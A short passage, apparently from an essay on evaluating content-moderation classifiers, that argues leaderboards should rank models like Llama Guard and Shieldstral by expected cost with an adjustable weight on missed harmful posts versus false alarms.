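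A public leaderboard serves buyers who weigh missed harmful posts and false alarms differently, so no single value of λ suits them all. It could sort models by expected cost at a stated default, say λ = 10, and let readers change it. At λ = 10, the expected cost per post is 0.18 for Llama Guard, 0.24 for flagging nothing and 0.33 for Shieldstral. Someone who chose Shieldstral for its higher macro average probably wouldn't know that they were accepting 23 extra false alarms for each additional harmful post caught.
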